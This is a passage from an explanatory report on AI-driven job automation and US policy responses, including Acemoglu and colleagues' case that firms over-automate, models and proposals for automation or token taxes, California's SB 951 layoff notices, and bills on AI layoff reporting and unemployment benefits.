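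They argue that firms buy too few of these tools because a firm can profit from automation that produces nothing extra. Suppose a clerk earns $8,000 more than she could elsewhere because she knows the suppliers. If a program makes her easy to replace, the firm can stop paying the $8,000, even if the program handles invoices no better than she does. Developers also have an incentive to favor automation, since they already sell it and many aim to build machines that can do everything people can.

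Three of the paper's nine proposals could directly affect clerks. Congress could tax software and labour more equally, since the current code taxes labour much more heavily. Workers could have a say in how firms use AI. They could also have legal rights over their expertise, so that a company could not freely train a program on its clerks' past decisions and then dismiss the clerks. The paper's most concrete proposals concern health care and education, where public money gives governments an influence over what people buy that they don't have over a wholesaler's accounts office.

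Critics can reasonably object that officials are unlikely to know which tools will help workers. Acemoglu and colleagues describe an app that guides cleaners through their tasks, and guess that its technology differs little from that of the app Amazon uses to monitor delivery drivers. They cannot say whether employers will use the cleaners' app for monitoring too. They suggest awarding prizes to competing developers, but doubt that American politics would tolerate many publicly funded failures.

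A tool that helps workers may also come to replace them as it improves. The paper predicts that AI will work better as a collaborator than as a replacement in most cases because it is not reliable enough to work alone. That argument weakens as AI makes fewer mistakes. A program that collects evidence for a dispute this year may settle the dispute itself next year. Equal tax treatment is easier to defend than subsidies for chosen tools because nobody has to predict which tools will end up replacing workers.

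Slowing automation also costs customers money. In the market where every rival has the software, they lose $800,000 from a year's delay, and some of them earn less than the clerks. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that automation lowers prices. They point to ride-hailing apps, which made drivers' knowledge of the streets less valuable but helped passengers and opened the work to many newcomers. The case for delay is much stronger for the software that saves only $60,000. A charge of $10,000 for each job it replaced would make buying it unprofitable, while the company that saves $1 million would pay the charge and go ahead.

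### Taxes on automation

Most arguments for taxing automation start from fairness or the need for revenue. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue that a tax could make even the firms better off, because dismissed workers spend less and the firm that dismissed them bears only part of the lost sales.

Suppose a task costs $100 in wages and AI can do it for $30. The dismissed worker recovers 30 percent of the lost income elsewhere and would have spent half of the rest on the industry's products, so each automated task costs the industry $35 in sales. If there are ten equal firms, the one that automates loses only $3.50 of those sales and keeps the full $70 saving. It keeps automating until fitting AI to the next task costs $66.50, but the firms would do best as a group if they all stopped at $35. In the model, they automate nearly twice as many tasks as they should,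 and a tax of $31.50 per automated task would correct this. Retraining reduces this excess automation, but a tax on profits or a universal basic income doesn't change it.

The result depends on how much income displaced workers lose. If they lose only 25 percent, the firms automate about 20 percent too much instead of 90 percent. Clerks dismissed by a plumbing wholesaler also spend less than half their pay on plumbing parts, so the argument applies to layoffs across the whole economy and gives little reason to tax one wholesaler's matching program.

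In the United States, automation taxes are still proposals. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists a tax on robots and equal tax rates for labour and capital among the options. Ramzanali argues that the AI industry enjoys tax breaks and contributes little revenue, and that the government would lose more revenue if AI eliminated jobs. In August 2026, Rep. Greg Casar announced a House bill against mass unemployment caused by AI (*Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). It would tax tokens, the small chunks of text that AI companies use to measure usage, and spend the money on jobs in construction, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona wants technology taxes to pay for an "AI Horizon Fund" for workers (Roll Call, *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'*,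 2026).

A token tax would be easy to collect because AI companies already count tokens to bill for them. But an accountant who uses AI to check a report would pay the same rate as a company that used it to replace its accounts department. A tax per dismissed worker would target job losses more precisely, but employers could avoid it by giving another reason for the dismissals or by leaving posts empty when people retire.

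### Warning workers about AI layoffs

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 951 on September 30, 2026. It requires employers to include information about AI in the notices they must send before mass layoffs, relocations or closures, if AI or other automation wholly or substantially causes the job losses. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the state's union federation sponsored the bill and that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it because of compliance costs and possible penalties. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, counts three states with such disclosure rules.

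Notice gives people time to look for work while they are still being paid. The new law leaves the 60-day notice period and the size of layoff that triggers it unchanged, according to *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026), a summary by the employment law firm Littler. A mass layoff in California generally means at least 50 people within 30 days, so the distributor could dismiss its ten clerks without giving notice.

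Two US Senate bills aim to produce better data. The *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), in committee since November 2025, would require large companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. Mark Warner, one of its sponsors, argues in *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025) that "good policy starts with good data". The *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), which Warner introduced with Ted Budd in April, would make disclosure voluntary.

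Employers attributed 142,393 announced job cuts to AI in 2026 through the end of November, according to a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas that Giella cites. That is 21 percent of all cuts, and more than twice the 54,694 at the same point in 2025. But a company may prefer to blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway because sales were weak. A reporting law with penalties for false statements might improve the figures, but it would still miss the young people whom firms never hire, and the payroll records suggest that most of the effect so far has been on them.

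Longer unemployment benefits can help displaced workers without anyone having to decide which layoffs AI caused. A bill that Senator Ron Wyden introduced in October 2026 would double benefits to 52 weeks if the unemployment rate jumped, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). But if software replaced clerks while other employers were hiring, the unemployment rate might barely move, and the clerks would then get no extra weeks.
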